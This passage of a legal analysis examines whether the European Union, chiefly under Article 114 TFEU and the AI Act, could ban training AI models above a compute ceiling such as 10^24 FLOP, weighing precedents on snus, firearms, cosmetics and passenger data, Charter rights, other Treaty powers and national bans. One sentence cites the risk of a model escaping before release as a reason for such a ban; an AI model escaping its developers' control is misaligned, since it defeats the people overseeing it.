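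The oral tobacco cases largely answer this question. Snus is moist tobacco that users place under the lip. The Community banned its sale in 1992, after some member states had acted against it, and exempted Sweden when it joined. Swedish Match, a manufacturer, challenged the renewed ban of 2001. Tobacco Control Laws' *The Queen on the Application of Swedish Match AB, et al* (2004) reports that the Court held the internal-market article to be a proper basis for the ban. The Court reasoned that the legislature's measures may include a definitive ban on marketing a product. Trade in snus did not have to increase for the ban to count as harmonisation.

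The ban on snus still applied to the sale of goods, so it shows that harmonisation can end a market, but not that the Union may forbid production by someone who does not intend to sell. Two older measures, the original snus ban and a 1991 directive that totally prohibited the use of certain dangerous substances, come a little closer to supporting such a ban. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission cited both when they defended the advertising ban, and the Court criticised neither when it annulled the advertising directive.

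The advertising judgment helps the Union rely on safety as a reason for a law. The Court said that if a measure meets the conditions for using the internal-market article, the legislature may treat public health as a decisive factor in its choices. The same reasoning should apply to safety, which Article 114(3) mentions by name. The Union can cite safety to explain why the ceiling is 10^24 and not 10^26, but it must still show an obstacle to trade or a distortion of competition.

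### Firearms and short selling

The Court of Justice's 2019 firearms ruling is probably the best precedent for a training ban. After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Copenhagen, the EU used Article 114 to tighten its 1991 firearms directive (Kirst, 2020). The new rules prohibited civilians from acquiring or possessing certain semi-automatic weapons, including long guns fitted with magazines of more than ten rounds. The Czech Republic challenged the rules, with support from Poland and Hungary. The Court rejected the challenge in full and confirmed that Article 114 was a valid legal basis (*The Court of Justice dismisses the action of the Czech Republic*, 2019).

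The 1991 directive was clearly connected to the market, because member states were abolishing checks at their common borders and wanted common rules on who could own a gun before they let guns cross freely. The Czech government argued that the 2017 changes concerned crime and terrorism and had little to do with trade. The Court answered that one must judge an amendment together with the law it amends. Once the Union has harmonised a field, it may adapt the rules to new dangers. Otherwise the legislature could not amend the old law to add stricter rules, but could repeal it and re-enact it with those same rules, which would make no sense.

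This suggests putting a training ban into the AI Act rather than a separate law. The Act already harmonises the market for general-purpose models, requires developers to reduce their risks and sets a threshold in FLOP, so a ceiling on training would look like an adjustment of that system to new dangers. A separate ban would invite the Court to ask what trade it was meant to facilitate. The amendment would still have to fit the Act, however, which is about finished models. Banning development would depart further from such a law than banning more guns departs from a law about guns.

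Someone would also have to decide on individual training runs, and the short-selling case is relevant here. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. After the financial crisis, the EU gave one of its agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), power to restrict or prohibit short selling in an emergency. According to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014), ESMA may adopt binding measures if there is a threat to the orderly functioning of financial markets or to the stability of the financial system.

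The United Kingdom objected that a decision to stop particular trades does not harmonise any laws. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen agreed that the power went beyond harmonisation and advised the Court to annul the provision (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2013). The judges disagreed. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Short selling regulation upheld* (2014), a note by the chambers of the British government's barristers, they classified the provision as an internal-market measure but had to stress how tightly the regulation limited ESMA's power. ESMA may act only against a threat with cross-border effects that national authorities have not dealt with adequately, and its measures lapse unless it renews them every three months.

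A training authority could meet similar conditions more easily than ESMA in some respects. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, an official would have little to decide except whether a run exceeds it. Approving runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would involve much more discretion, so the law would need to state grounds for refusal and allow appeals to a court. A permanent ban would also lack the time limit of an emergency measure. The judgment therefore supports a power to halt runs inside the Union, but not a provision that gives the head of the treaty's technical body an unrestricted choice of ceiling.

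### The cosmetics rules

EU cosmetics law forbids companies to sell cosmetics in the Union if the products or their ingredients were tested on animals for cosmetic purposes. It also forbids anyone to carry out such tests within the Union. The testing ban took effect in 2004 for finished products and in 2009 for ingredients, and the sales ban took full effect in 2013. The Union adopted both bans under the internal-market article, and they are now in Article 18 of the Cosmetics Regulation.

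Testing cosmetics on animals, like training a model, takes place inside a company before a product reaches the market. In both cases, a harmful process does not necessarily leave a defect in the product; a cream tested on rabbits may be identical to one that was not. The EU still prohibits the testing, and it also bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals so that companies cannot test abroad and sell in Europe. A training ban could likewise prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP in the Union and the sale there of models produced by such runs elsewhere.

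Member states also had different rules on testing cosmetics on animals before the EU acted. The United Kingdom, then a member, stopped licensing such tests in 1998. A laboratory could move its tests to another member state, just as a developer could move a training run.

The wording of the test ban limits its value as a precedent. The ban covers tests performed "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation", meaning tests to show that a cosmetic is safe to sell. A company that tests the same ingredient to satisfy a different law may be acting lawfully. If the Union copied this wording, it could ban training for models that a developer wants to release in the EU, but the ban would not cover the Frankfurt company, which has no plan to release anything.

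The Court has also never decided whether the internal-market article supports the test ban. France challenged the animal-testing provisions in 2003, but the Court dismissed the case as inadmissible in 2005 because France had asked it to annul only part of a set of rules that could not be separated. In 2016 the Court interpreted the sales ban, holding that a company may not rely on the results of new animal tests abroad to prove that a cosmetic is safe for the EU market. That ruling also concerned the link between the test and the sale. The EU legislature has banned an activity inside laboratories for more than twenty years, which is good evidence of practice, but the Court has not confirmed that the EU has the competence to do so.

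### The AI Act's existing bans

Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits some AI practices outright, including manipulating people into harmful decisions, social scoring, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The Union adopted most of these bans under Article 114, although it relied on Article 16 for certain rules on biometric data and law enforcement. The bans based on Article 114 make it hard to argue that the Union can use that article to set conditions for AI but never to forbid it.

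In July 2026 the legislature relied on Article 114 alone to add two more prohibitions through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not release or use systems to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or to produce child sexual abuse material. A provider can break the rule without intending the system for this if the system's design, training, architecture or capabilities make the result foreseeable and reproducible, and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards.

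Training therefore matters under the new rule as a fact about the finished system. The legislature restricted the marketing and use of these systems but did not make the training itself illegal. It may have chosen this limit because of the legal basis, but it also had practical reasons. Ordinary image models can produce nudes unless restrained, and lawmakers wanted companies to restrain them. Frontier training is different if the danger arises before release, for example because a model escapes or its developer uses it in secret. Article 5 contains no precedent for regulating that danger.

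The prohibition on inferring emotions supports applying Article 114 to purely internal activity. An employer that builds an emotion-inference system for its own offices and never sells it still breaks the law by putting it into service or using it. The legislature evidently believed that Article 114 covered this conduct. The Court might take the same view of a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, but it would also have to find that Article 114 covers training before any use.

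### Training for internal use is not trade

A developer that trains a model for its own use sells nothing and need not send anything across a border. An EU ban would dictate which calculations it may perform on its own computers. The Frankfurt company could compare its run to an ashtray in a café, because banning the run would not help anyone else to buy or sell anything. The model might make the company more productive, but that would not be enough either. Electricity, office furniture and staff training do the same, and if every difference in productivity justified an EU law, Article 114 would become the general power that the Court refused to recognise in 2000.

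One of several replies open to the Union is that its training ban could be partly a rule against evasion. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted in the advertising case that a measure may include provisions that do not themselves help trade if they are necessary to prevent circumvention of its main prohibitions. A developer can call a model internal during training and release it a month later, or keep the model and sell only what it produces. No inspector can tell from the chips which of these the developer intends. On this argument, the Union could ban sales of models above the ceiling as the main rule and add the training ban to make that rule enforceable.

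This works only if the training ban really is secondary to the sales ban. Under the example treaty, the sales ban would be the secondary one, because the drafters mainly want to stop dangerous models from being created. A judge might conclude that the Union had invented the sales ban to justify the training ban.

The firearms case gives a better answer. The Court allowed the Union to prohibit possession of a gun even by someone who was not trading either, because common rules on possession made it possible to open the market in guns. In the second advertising case, in 2006, the Court held that a law based on the internal-market article need not be linked to cross-border trade in every situation it covers. If the amended AI Act sustains a real market in models and computing services, the same rule is not unlawful just because it also covers some purely domestic training runs.

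*Titanium Dioxide* is also relevant because the pollution occurred inside the factory and the Court looked at its effect on competition between producers. A company that trains a model to write its own software competes with companies that are not allowed to train one. That seems enough for Article 114 to cover commercial training, even if the developer never releases the model. It is not enough to cover an army or intelligence service, which does not compete in a market, and it is doubtful for a university that trains a model only to study it. The Union might include universities to prevent evasion, but it would probably need another legal basis for armies and intelligence services.

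### A treaty against catastrophe is about security

The other main objection is that the example treaty aims to prevent the creation of superintelligence, not to regulate trade. The Court usually determines a measure's legal basis from its aim and content, and a measure that only incidentally harmonises market conditions needs a different basis. Adding recitals about market fragmentation would not solve this problem, because the Court checks whether an act actually pursues its stated aims. A challenger could add that even if the measure fully succeeded in the market, it would fail by the treaty's own standard if one secret training run continued.

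This worry has a precedent in the passenger-data case. The United States required airlines to give its border authorities data about passengers, such as names and itineraries. In May 2004 the Commission decided that the American authorities protected the data adequately, and the Council approved an agreement with the United States under the internal-market article. The European Parliament challenged both decisions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2006) annulled them.

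The airlines had collected the data commercially, to sell tickets and fly passengers. According to the summary of *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2006), this made no difference, because the transfer took place within a framework that public authorities had set up for public security and the airlines did not need the transfer to provide their services. A training ban looks similar on this view. Developers train for commercial reasons, but governments would impose the ban for security, and no developer needs it to do business. The case also resembles a ban under a treaty because the Community had used its internal-market power to conclude an international agreement.

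The grounds for the annulment were narrow, however. The Commission's decision depended on the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which expressly excluded processing for public security, defence and criminal law. The Court held that the transfers fell under this exclusion. It did not say that Article 114 can never support a law with a security purpose. In 2006, the Treaties also placed police cooperation and foreign policy in separate "pillars" with their own procedures, and Mendez, in *Passenger Name Record Agreement*, treats the case as a product of that complicated arrangement. The Lisbon Treaty abolished the pillars in 2009, though it kept special rules for foreign and security policy.

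The Court showed the limits of the passenger-data ruling in *Ireland v Parliament and Council* (C-301/06), also in 2009. The EU had required telephone and internet companies to store data about their customers' communications so that police could use it later. Ireland relied on the passenger-data case and argued that this was a measure against crime. The Court upheld the internal-market basis because the directive regulated what companies had to do and left police access to other laws. National storage rules had differed and imposed very different costs. The Court later struck down the directive because it violated privacy rights, not because the EU lacked the competence to adopt it.

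EU firearms law offers another precedent. *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence* (Wahl, 2020) describes the 2019 judgment in *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* as accepting a public-security measure within the power to harmonise. According to the judgment, the legislature had amended the firearms directive in 2008 partly to bring a security treaty, a United Nations protocol on illegal firearms, into EU law after the Commission signed it for the Community. An AI treaty could be implemented the same way if the EU law regulated what companies may train and excluded the states' own security work.

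The Commission might try to enforce the treaty without new legislation by issuing a decision under the existing AI Act, perhaps by stretching its power to request measures against systemic risk. But because of the Act's exclusions, the Court could annul that decision for the same reason it annulled the one on passenger data. The Parliament and the Council would first have to amend the exclusion in Article 2(8).

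These cases make it more likely than not that Article 114 could support a ban on training by companies, including those that keep their models to themselves, if the legislature shows that national laws would probably diverge and writes the ban into a broader set of market rules. Article 114 almost certainly cannot support the example treaty's rule that defence ministries must obey the ceiling and admit inspectors. How much of that rule the Union could still impose would depend on its other powers and the scope of the national-security exclusions.

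### Proportionality and subsidiarity

Even with a valid legal basis, an EU measure must be suitable for its aim and go no further than necessary. The Court reviews whether it meets this test, but in complex technical and political matters it usually intervenes only if the measure is manifestly inappropriate. That standard helped the Union in the second *Swedish Match* case in 2018 (C-151/17), when the company argued that snus is less harmful than cigarettes and that banning it deprived smokers of an alternative. Delhomme, in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court*, reports that the Court upheld the ban against claims based on proportionality, subsidiarity, equal treatment and several Charter rights.

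Critics could object that an EU ban without a treaty merely sends training abroad. A treaty with the United States and China would remove most of that objection, so the Union would have good reason to make the ban take effect only when the treaty does. The level of the ceiling is harder to defend, because the drafters guessed it and DeepSeek-V3 exceeded it without causing a catastrophe. A company could argue that inspections, safety tests or licences would be enough for a $700,000 run. The Union would cite the drafters' reasons for a low ceiling and the precautionary principle, which allows action before scientists are certain. But that principle still requires a scientific assessment of the risk, and the Union would not meet this requirement by copying a number from a treaty.

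The Commission would therefore be wise to publish an assessment even if governments were in a hurry. In the firearms case, the Czech Republic complained that the legislature had acted without a formal impact assessment. The Court did not annul the directive for this reason, because lawmakers could rely on other studies and consultations, including an evaluation of the old directive. Lawmakers could likewise adopt a training ban without a formal assessment if the AI Office had evidence from its evaluations and incident reports. A treaty deadline alone would be poor evidence that 10^24 was the right ceiling.

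Subsidiarity allows the Union to act in a field it shares with member states only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The argument on this point is strong because training runs can move between data centres within days, which would make a ban in one country easy to avoid. An opponent could object that if every member state had signed the treaty, each would already have to impose the ban. The EU would then have to show why 27 national laws with the same ceiling were insufficient, probably by pointing to differences in how states count computation and how willing they are to enforce the ban. National parliaments would see the proposal before adoption. If a third of their votes opposed it on subsidiarity grounds, the Commission would have to review it but could then keep it.

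### The freedoms of research and business

The Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research in Article 13, the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and property in Article 17. Article 52 allows limits on these rights if they have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest and are proportionate. The Court gives legislatures considerable freedom to limit business activity, so a company that challenged a ban because it wanted to train larger models and earn more from them would probably lose if the safety case was reasonable. Owners of expensive chips could complain that the ban reduced their value, but they could still use the chips for smaller training runs, for running existing models or for other computation.

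The Digital Omnibus gives lawmakers a model for defending a ban. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the new prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but justify this by their narrow scope. They point out that the rules apply only to realistic images of identifiable people, exclude images made with consent, and call for reasonable safeguards when a system has other purposes. A ceiling on training operations would be much blunter, because it would stop a useful medical model and a dangerous general one at the same number of operations unless developers could apply for an exemption.

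Researchers would have a better claim than companies, because a limit on model size can prevent scientists from studying how abilities emerge in large models. The Union could reply that the ban does not destroy the essence of scientific freedom, since it still allows smaller experiments, theory, publication and the study of existing models. It could also permit individual projects under strict supervision. Similarly, the firearms directive lets national authorities exceptionally authorise prohibited weapons for research and other stated purposes. The example treaty lets its technical body approve some larger runs, so an EU version would need to let universities apply for approval and appeal a refusal in court.

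The treaty's restrictions on research into more efficient training would be much harder to defend under Article 13 than the training ban. They would forbid people to pursue and publish ideas, even ones that need very little computation, because someone else might use them to evade the ceiling. Their connection to Article 114 is also weaker, since theoretical research at a university is further from the market than a training run in a commercial data centre. If the Union put both prohibitions in one law and a court could not separate them, a successful challenge to the research rules could bring down the training ban too, as happened to the lawful parts of the tobacco advertising directive in 2000. Putting them in separate laws would be safer.

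## Which other EU powers could be used

A training ban based on Article 114 would have gaps, especially for universities and armies, and the article is the wrong basis for prison sentences or for a share in a joint laboratory. Other Treaty articles could fill some of these gaps, but lawmakers may not choose one merely for its convenient voting rule, because the Court of Justice reviews the choice.

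### How the Court picks a legal basis

The Court of Justice's *Commission v Council (Accord avec le Kazakhstan)* (2018) requires the choice of a measure's legal basis to rest on objective factors that judges can review, including the measure's aim and content. If a measure has one main purpose and the rest is incidental, it needs only the EU treaty article that fits the main purpose. Exceptionally, if it has several inextricably linked purposes and none is incidental to another, it needs several articles, and their procedures must be compatible. In *Titanium Dioxide*, the Court refused to combine two articles because the unanimity rule in one would have undermined the Parliament's role under the other.

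The legal basis also determines the voting rule, so opponents of a ban would want the Court to treat the ban as foreign policy, where one government can normally block a decision. The Commission would want the Court to reject that classification.

### When a treaty is foreign policy

Article 24 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* excludes legislative acts from foreign and security policy. The Council can therefore use this power to commit the member states to a common position, but not to enact a general training ban for companies. Article 24 also denies the Court jurisdiction over this policy, except to rule on where it ends and the Union's other powers begin, and to review sanctions against individuals and companies. In 2024 the Court accepted some further cases about acts that involve no political or strategic choice, but joining an AI treaty with the United States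 and China would plainly involve one.

These limits remain contested. The Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026 on whether the Union may join the European Convention on Human Rights. When it last refused, the Court would not let the human-rights court in Strasbourg review foreign-policy acts that the Court of Justice itself could not review. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, points out that the Treaties' design for foreign policy has not changed since then.

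The Kazakhstan case shows how much security content a treaty can have without becoming foreign policy. The Union and its member states signed a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan in 2015. Two years later the Council settled the EU's position on the rules of procedure of the agreement's joint bodies and the creation of three subcommittees. It added the foreign-policy article that requires unanimity to the decision's legal basis, and the Commission sued.

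Most of the agreement's 287 articles concerned trade or development. Its clauses on arms control, non-proliferation and crisis management only declared what the parties would aim for and discuss, without determining how. The Court of Justice therefore treated those clauses as incidental and annulled the decision, though it kept the decision's effects in force. For a similar agreement with Armenia, the Council split its decision in two to keep unanimity for the foreign-policy part. The Court annulled both halves in 2021.

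The example treaty is much harder to classify. It has a security purpose throughout, and its obligations are concrete. The Council could call it arms control, since it aims to prevent a catastrophe, provides for American and Chinese inspectors and binds defence ministries. The Council could also cite the Tanzania case of 2016, about an agreement to hand over suspected pirates caught by the EU's naval mission. That agreement regulated detention and trials, but the Court accepted that it was mainly foreign policy because it served the mission.

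The Commission would reply that nearly all the example treaty's daily work concerns companies: how much they may compute, where they keep their chips and who they sell them to. It would probably win if the treaty covered only companies, but with no exemption for governments, its chances are close to even.

Whether the treaty is mainly foreign policy would still matter long after the EU had joined. Under Article 218(9) TFEU, the Council decides what position the EU takes in a treaty's bodies, and the voting rule depends on the field the decision covers. Suppose the treaty's Executive Council had thirty days to confirm an emergency cut in the ceiling, and the EU had a vote. If the treaty was mainly foreign policy, one reluctant government could keep the EU from agreeing on its position in time.

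### Trade policy

Article 207 gives the Union power over external trade, and the conditional-access case shows when a treaty falls under that power. A Council of Europe convention requires its parties to act against illegal devices for watching encrypted pay television. The Council signed it under Article 114 because the EU had had similar internal rules since 1998, but the Commission wanted Article 207. According to EU Law Radar, five governments intervened in support of the Council, and the European Parliament intervened in support of the Commission. In October 2013 the Court annulled the Council's decision because the convention fell mainly within trade policy. The convention extended protection to markets outside the EU and so helped European companies sell there.

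A treaty can thus rest on one article while the EU law with nearly the same rules rests on another. But trade policy has a limit, which *No mixed feelings* (2015) takes from a judgment on patents three months earlier. To fall under trade policy, an act must be essentially intended to promote, facilitate or govern international trade, and must affect it directly and immediately, not merely have implications for it.

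A German company that trains a model on German chips for its own use is outside this definition. Article 207 does reach much of what surrounds training:

- exports of AI chips and of ASML's lithography machines
- the sending of a model's files to a customer abroad
- the rental of European computing power to a foreign developer
- imports of models whose developers exceeded the ceiling elsewhere

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, which rests on Article 207, already requires a licence from national authorities to export listed civilian goods that also have military uses. It also covers software and technology sent electronically. Listed goods move freely between member states, except for a shorter list of especially sensitive ones. The example treaty controls every transfer of chip-making equipment, so the Union would have to extend that shorter list or regulate internal sales under Article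 114.

The Court's 2001 opinion on the Cartagena Protocol suggests that the whole treaty could not count as trade policy just because it restricts sales. The protocol controls shipments of living genetically modified organisms across borders, but the Court placed it under environmental policy because its main aim was to protect biodiversity. Similarly, the sales rules in the example treaty serve the limit on training.

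### Criminal penalties

Article 83(2) lets the Union set minimum rules on crimes and punishments in a field it has already harmonised, where common criminal law is essential to carry out an EU policy effectively. The Union would therefore have to adopt a training ban under Article 114 first, and could then require every member state to make violations a crime. The example treaty requires deterrent penalties at least for its research restrictions, and the AI Act's fines would hardly deter the Frankfurt company.

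The 2024 directive on environmental crime is a useful model. For the worst offences, it requires national law to set the maximum fine for companies at no less than 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million. It also sets minimum levels for the maximum prison terms that individuals can face, and the threat of prison may deter managers more than a fine deters their company.

The procedure would be the same as for the original ban, with the Council deciding by qualified majority together with the Parliament. But a government that believes the draft would harm fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system can refer it to the European Council, and the referral suspends the procedure. If the leaders cannot agree, nine or more states may go ahead without the rest. Denmark does not take part in such directives and Ireland chooses case by case, so the same illegal training run might lead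 to prison in Germany and only a fine in Denmark. National police and prosecutors would handle all enforcement.

### Emergency economic measures

Article 122(1) is the fastest power on the list. The Council can adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, without the Parliament. The Council used the article to cap some electricity producers' revenues during the 2022 energy crisis, so it can be used to impose burdens on companies.

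Mańko (2025), in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU*, describes two constraints on the use of Article 122 that matter for a training ban. The Council's lawyers say that measures under the article must be economic. The head of the Commission's legal service has taken a broader view, under which a non-economic measure qualifies if it has significant economic consequences. A training ban would have such consequences, but so does almost every law. The Council's lawyers also say that the measures must be temporary. Others disagree and point to two permanent frameworks that the Council adopted under the article, one for emergency support and one for medical supplies in a health crisis. Mańko observes that even these apply only during an emergency.

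The Court may soon narrow Article 122. In May 2025 the Council used it for SAFE, a scheme of defence loans to member states, and the Parliament sued in August. According to the Council of the European Union, the Parliament argues that the scheme's aim and content are those of industrial policy, which Article 173 covers. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that Article 122 cannot provide the democratic legitimacy that a long-term change in Europe's defence needs. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Courageous or Naïve about the Reparations Loan for Ukraine?* (2026), Christoph Turecek of the University of Vienna complains that the institutions are turning Article 122 from a last resort into a routine tool, and cites the Commission's attempt to use it for a loan to Ukraine.

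These objections would be even stronger against a permanent ban on training. Governments would have negotiated the treaty for months or years, and could hardly claim that it surprised them. A short freeze after an AI system had disrupted payments or electricity supply would be easier to defend. The Council could also order owners to register their chip clusters, which would help governments meet the example treaty's 120-day deadline. A developer could not defeat such an order merely by citing the AI Act's exclusion for research and development, because, as Mańko explains, acts under Article 122 do not rank below ordinary legislation. The Parliament and the Council could meanwhile work on a lasting law.

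### Sanctions

Under Article 215, the Union can cut economic ties with foreign countries or freeze the assets of particular people and organisations. The Council first adopts a foreign-policy decision, normally by unanimity, and then, by qualified majority, a regulation that binds everyone in the EU. The Council only has to inform the Parliament. Anyone on a sanctions list can challenge the listing in court, and many do.

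The EU can use sanctions to stop a data centre in Frankfurt from serving a targeted customer. It already forbids European companies to provide IT consultancy to the Russian government, and it could likewise forbid them to rent chips to a developer in a country that rejected the treaty. But the EU must choose a specific target for sanctions and have reasons for the choice. A general rule for all European developers would in effect be legislation, and if the EU put Mistral on a sanctions list merely because it planned a large training run, Mistral could successfully challenge the listing.

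### Research and a joint developer

Articles 182 to 187 allow the Union to fund research, set the conditions for taking part and create bodies to carry it out. EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers with the member states, is a joint undertaking set up under Article 187. The Union could cap training runs on these machines through the terms of access, and could attach the same condition to its research grants. This might be the quickest way to enforce the ceiling at any of the seven planned gigafactories that depend on EU money or contracts.

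Article 4(3) allows the Union to run its own research programmes, but its action must not prevent member states from exercising their own powers in research. The Union therefore cannot use the research articles to forbid France from funding a French model above the ceiling. The ordinary rule that EU legislation displaces national legislation does not apply to this power.

The same articles are the best legal basis for joining a single international AI developer. Article 186 lets the EU cooperate on research with other countries and international organisations, including through agreements, which the Council would conclude by qualified majority. The Council would also need the Parliament's consent if the developer had its own institutions or cost the EU budget a large sum, and both would surely be true of a serious project. The EU could then set up a joint undertaking under Article 187 to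 hold Europe's share, pay its contribution and perhaps host a data centre. The Council would only have to consult the Parliament before creating that body.

This legal basis works if the developer is a research project within the Union's programmes. If it mainly sold AI services, industrial policy under Article 173 would fit better, though that article does not let the Union harmonise national laws. Neither basis can give the developer a monopoly. A rule that makes Mistral stop training while the joint project continues would have to come from Article 114, and Mistral would object that training that endangers humanity should not be allowed just because the Union partly owns the laboratory.

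### The residual clause

Article 352 allows the Union to act when the Treaties set an objective but provide no power to achieve it. The Council must be unanimous and the European Parliament must consent. In 2009, Germany's Constitutional Court held that the German minister may not agree to such a measure until the German parliament has passed a law approving it.

The Union may not use the clause to pursue its foreign and security policy aims. EUR-Lex's *Declaration on Article 352* (2012), which the governments attached to the Lisbon Treaty, also rules out action that pursues only the broad goals in Article 3(1) of the Treaty on European Union, such as peace. A regulation whose sole stated aim was to protect the world from superintelligence would be open to challenge on both grounds. The Union would have to tie it to a more specific objective, such as scientific and technological advance or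 a well-functioning internal market.

Article 352 therefore has a modest role. It might cover a university that trains a huge model purely for study, if the Court held that Article 114 did not. It would not cover training by an army. Lawmakers also could not cite it merely as a backup to another article, because it applies only when no other article is sufficient.

### Putting the powers together

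| Power | Reach over training inside the EU | Vote in the Council | Parliament's role | Review by the Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign and security policy | Commits governments; no general law for companies | Normally unanimity | Consulted and informed | Very limited |
| Trade (207) | Foreign customers, chip exports, imported models | Normally qualified majority | Legislates jointly; consents to treaties | Full |
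| Criminal penalties (83(2)) | Punishes breaches of an existing ban | Qualified majority, with an emergency brake | Legislates jointly, if the ban rests on Article 114 | Full |
| Emergency measures (122(1)) | Possibly a temporary freeze | Qualified majority | None in the Treaty | Full |
| Sanctions (215) | Listed people and foreign targets | Unanimity, then qualified majority | Informed | Full for regulations and individual listings |
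| Research (182 to 187) | EU-funded runs and shared computers | Qualified majority | Legislates jointly on main programmes; consulted on joint undertakings | Full |
| Residual clause (352) | Possibly non-commercial civilian runs | Unanimity | Consents | Full |

No article in the table could replace Article 114 as the basis for a lasting ban that applies to companies. The most promising package is an amendment to the AI Act under that article, stricter export rules under Article 207 and, once the ban exists, a directive on penalties under Article 83(2). All three normally need only a qualified majority and the Parliament's agreement. If the Union also needed Article 352 to cover universities, it should use a separate regulation so that one government's veto could not block the rules for companies. Article 122 could cover the first few months, but the Union should avoid relying on it until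 the Court has ruled on SAFE.

This package would not cover training by governments themselves. The 27 governments could commit to the ceiling by a unanimous foreign-policy decision, to the extent that national security allows. If one later broke that commitment in a military data centre, the Commission could not take it to the Court.

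## Whether a member state could ban training by itself

Suppose the German parliament bans training general-purpose models with more than 10^24 FLOP on German territory, with no treaty in force and no proposal from the Commission. The company near Frankfurt would then have to abandon its 10^26 FLOP training run or successfully challenge the law in court. Its best argument would be that the AI Act already prevents member states from imposing such a ban.

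### Whether the AI Act pre-empts the ban

The company would start with recital 1, which bars national restrictions on the "development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act authorises them (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu). Training is development, and no article authorises a national ceiling. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, supports a broad reading. It argues that the Act occupies almost the entire policy space for AI systems but imposes real duties on only a fraction of them. Under such maximum harmonisation, member states may not add to the common rules, even where those rules demand very little.

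Germany would cite Article 2(8), which excludes research and development before release from the Act. In a 2024 case about Airbnb, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar wrote that a regulation does not preclude national rules that fall outside its scope. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, quotes him but thinks his principle is of little use for AI, because the Act covers every sector except those it expressly excludes, such as defence. Article 2(8) is also an express exclusion, so the principle seems to apply to training even on Burelli's view. Germany could also rely on a protocol to the EU Treaties, under which Union legislation in a shared field displaces the member states only on the elements it governs, not in the whole field.

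Whether a member state could ban training by itself depends mainly on how a court interprets the Act's lack of rules on training. The Act applies to a simple translation program on sale in the EU but imposes almost no duties on its maker, and a court can fairly treat that as a decision to leave such programs alone. The legislature excluded models still in training from the Act altogether, so it is difficult to interpret the lack of rules on training as a decision that training should be unrestricted.

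The company has two more arguments from the text of the EU AI Act. Article 2(8), as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, requires pre-market work to follow "applicable Union law" and does not mention national law. But if that omission freed developers from national law, they could also ignore German building and employment law, which nobody thinks they may do. Recital 25 is more useful to the company, because it calls for respect for the freedom of science. But the same recital also states that the Act should not otherwise affect research and development before release, and overriding national rules on research would affect them a great deal.

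Recital 1 also mentions systems but not models. Article 2(8) and recital 25 name both, so the drafters knew how to include models. The drafting history probably explains the difference. The Commission's 2021 proposal already contained the sentence about national restrictions, but it had no chapter on general-purpose models and no exclusion for research. The legislature added both later and left the sentence unchanged.

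Still, it would be odd if a state could evade the recital by banning models, since every chatbot contains one. The recital should therefore cover models on the market, which the Act regulates in detail, but not models in training, because a recital cannot override Article 2(8). The 2026 amendments do not settle this. Under their fourth recital, on EUR-Lex, authorities should avoid overlaps when they enforce "sectoral and national laws", which implies that some national law still applies, without specifying which.

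Germany has the better argument if the developer has no plan to release the model in the EU. If the developer does plan a release, Germany's chances are weaker, perhaps no better than even. The AI Act's risk duties, which the Commission applies from the start of pre-training, imply that a company may train a model above 10^25 FLOP if it manages the risks, and a national ban would forbid that training. Developers would then have a reason to announce an EU release, even if they didn't plan one, to escape the German ban. The announcement would bring them under the AI Act, which the Frankfurt company had avoided.

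### What happened to Italy's law

When Italy drafted its own AI law, the Commission formally warned that the draft might breach EU law. The Italian government introduced the bill in March 2024, before the Council had adopted the AI Act, and notified it to the Commission on 2 August. The Commission issued its warning, called a detailed opinion, in early November.

Accounts of the opinion differ. Burelli, who relied on a parliamentary record, says it criticised two provisions, a preference for data centres in Italy in public purchasing and a duty to mark AI-made broadcasts with the letters "IA". The list in Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* is longer and includes the bill's own definition of AI models, its penalties, and its limits on the use of AI in the professions. The Commission may have put formal objections and milder comments into one document, which could explain the difference.

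The Italian parliament conceded most points. *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025) reports that the Senate deleted the labelling rules, took its definition of a model from the AI Act, and made the preference for domestic data centres optional for authorities instead of mandatory. Parliament also replaced a general duty to respect EU law with a more specific clause, according to *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*. Courts must interpret the resulting law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), in conformity with the AI Act. Its Article 3(5) adds that the law creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. Hogan Lovells traces this wording to Italy's exchanges with the Commission.

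Article 3(2) of the Italian law requires reliable, safe and transparent data and processes in the development of general-purpose models, but under Article 3(5) this is a principle that creates no new duty. Article 16 could matter more because it instructs the government to regulate AI training, including the rights and obligations of those who do it, injunctions and penalties, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) explains. Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* points out that these rules, due by October 2026, may not go beyond the AI Act either. Italian ministers have given preliminary approval to two decrees, according to noze's *AI*, which lists their subjects as supervisory authorities, staff training, police biometrics, civil liability and a new criminal offence. It lists no limit on computation.

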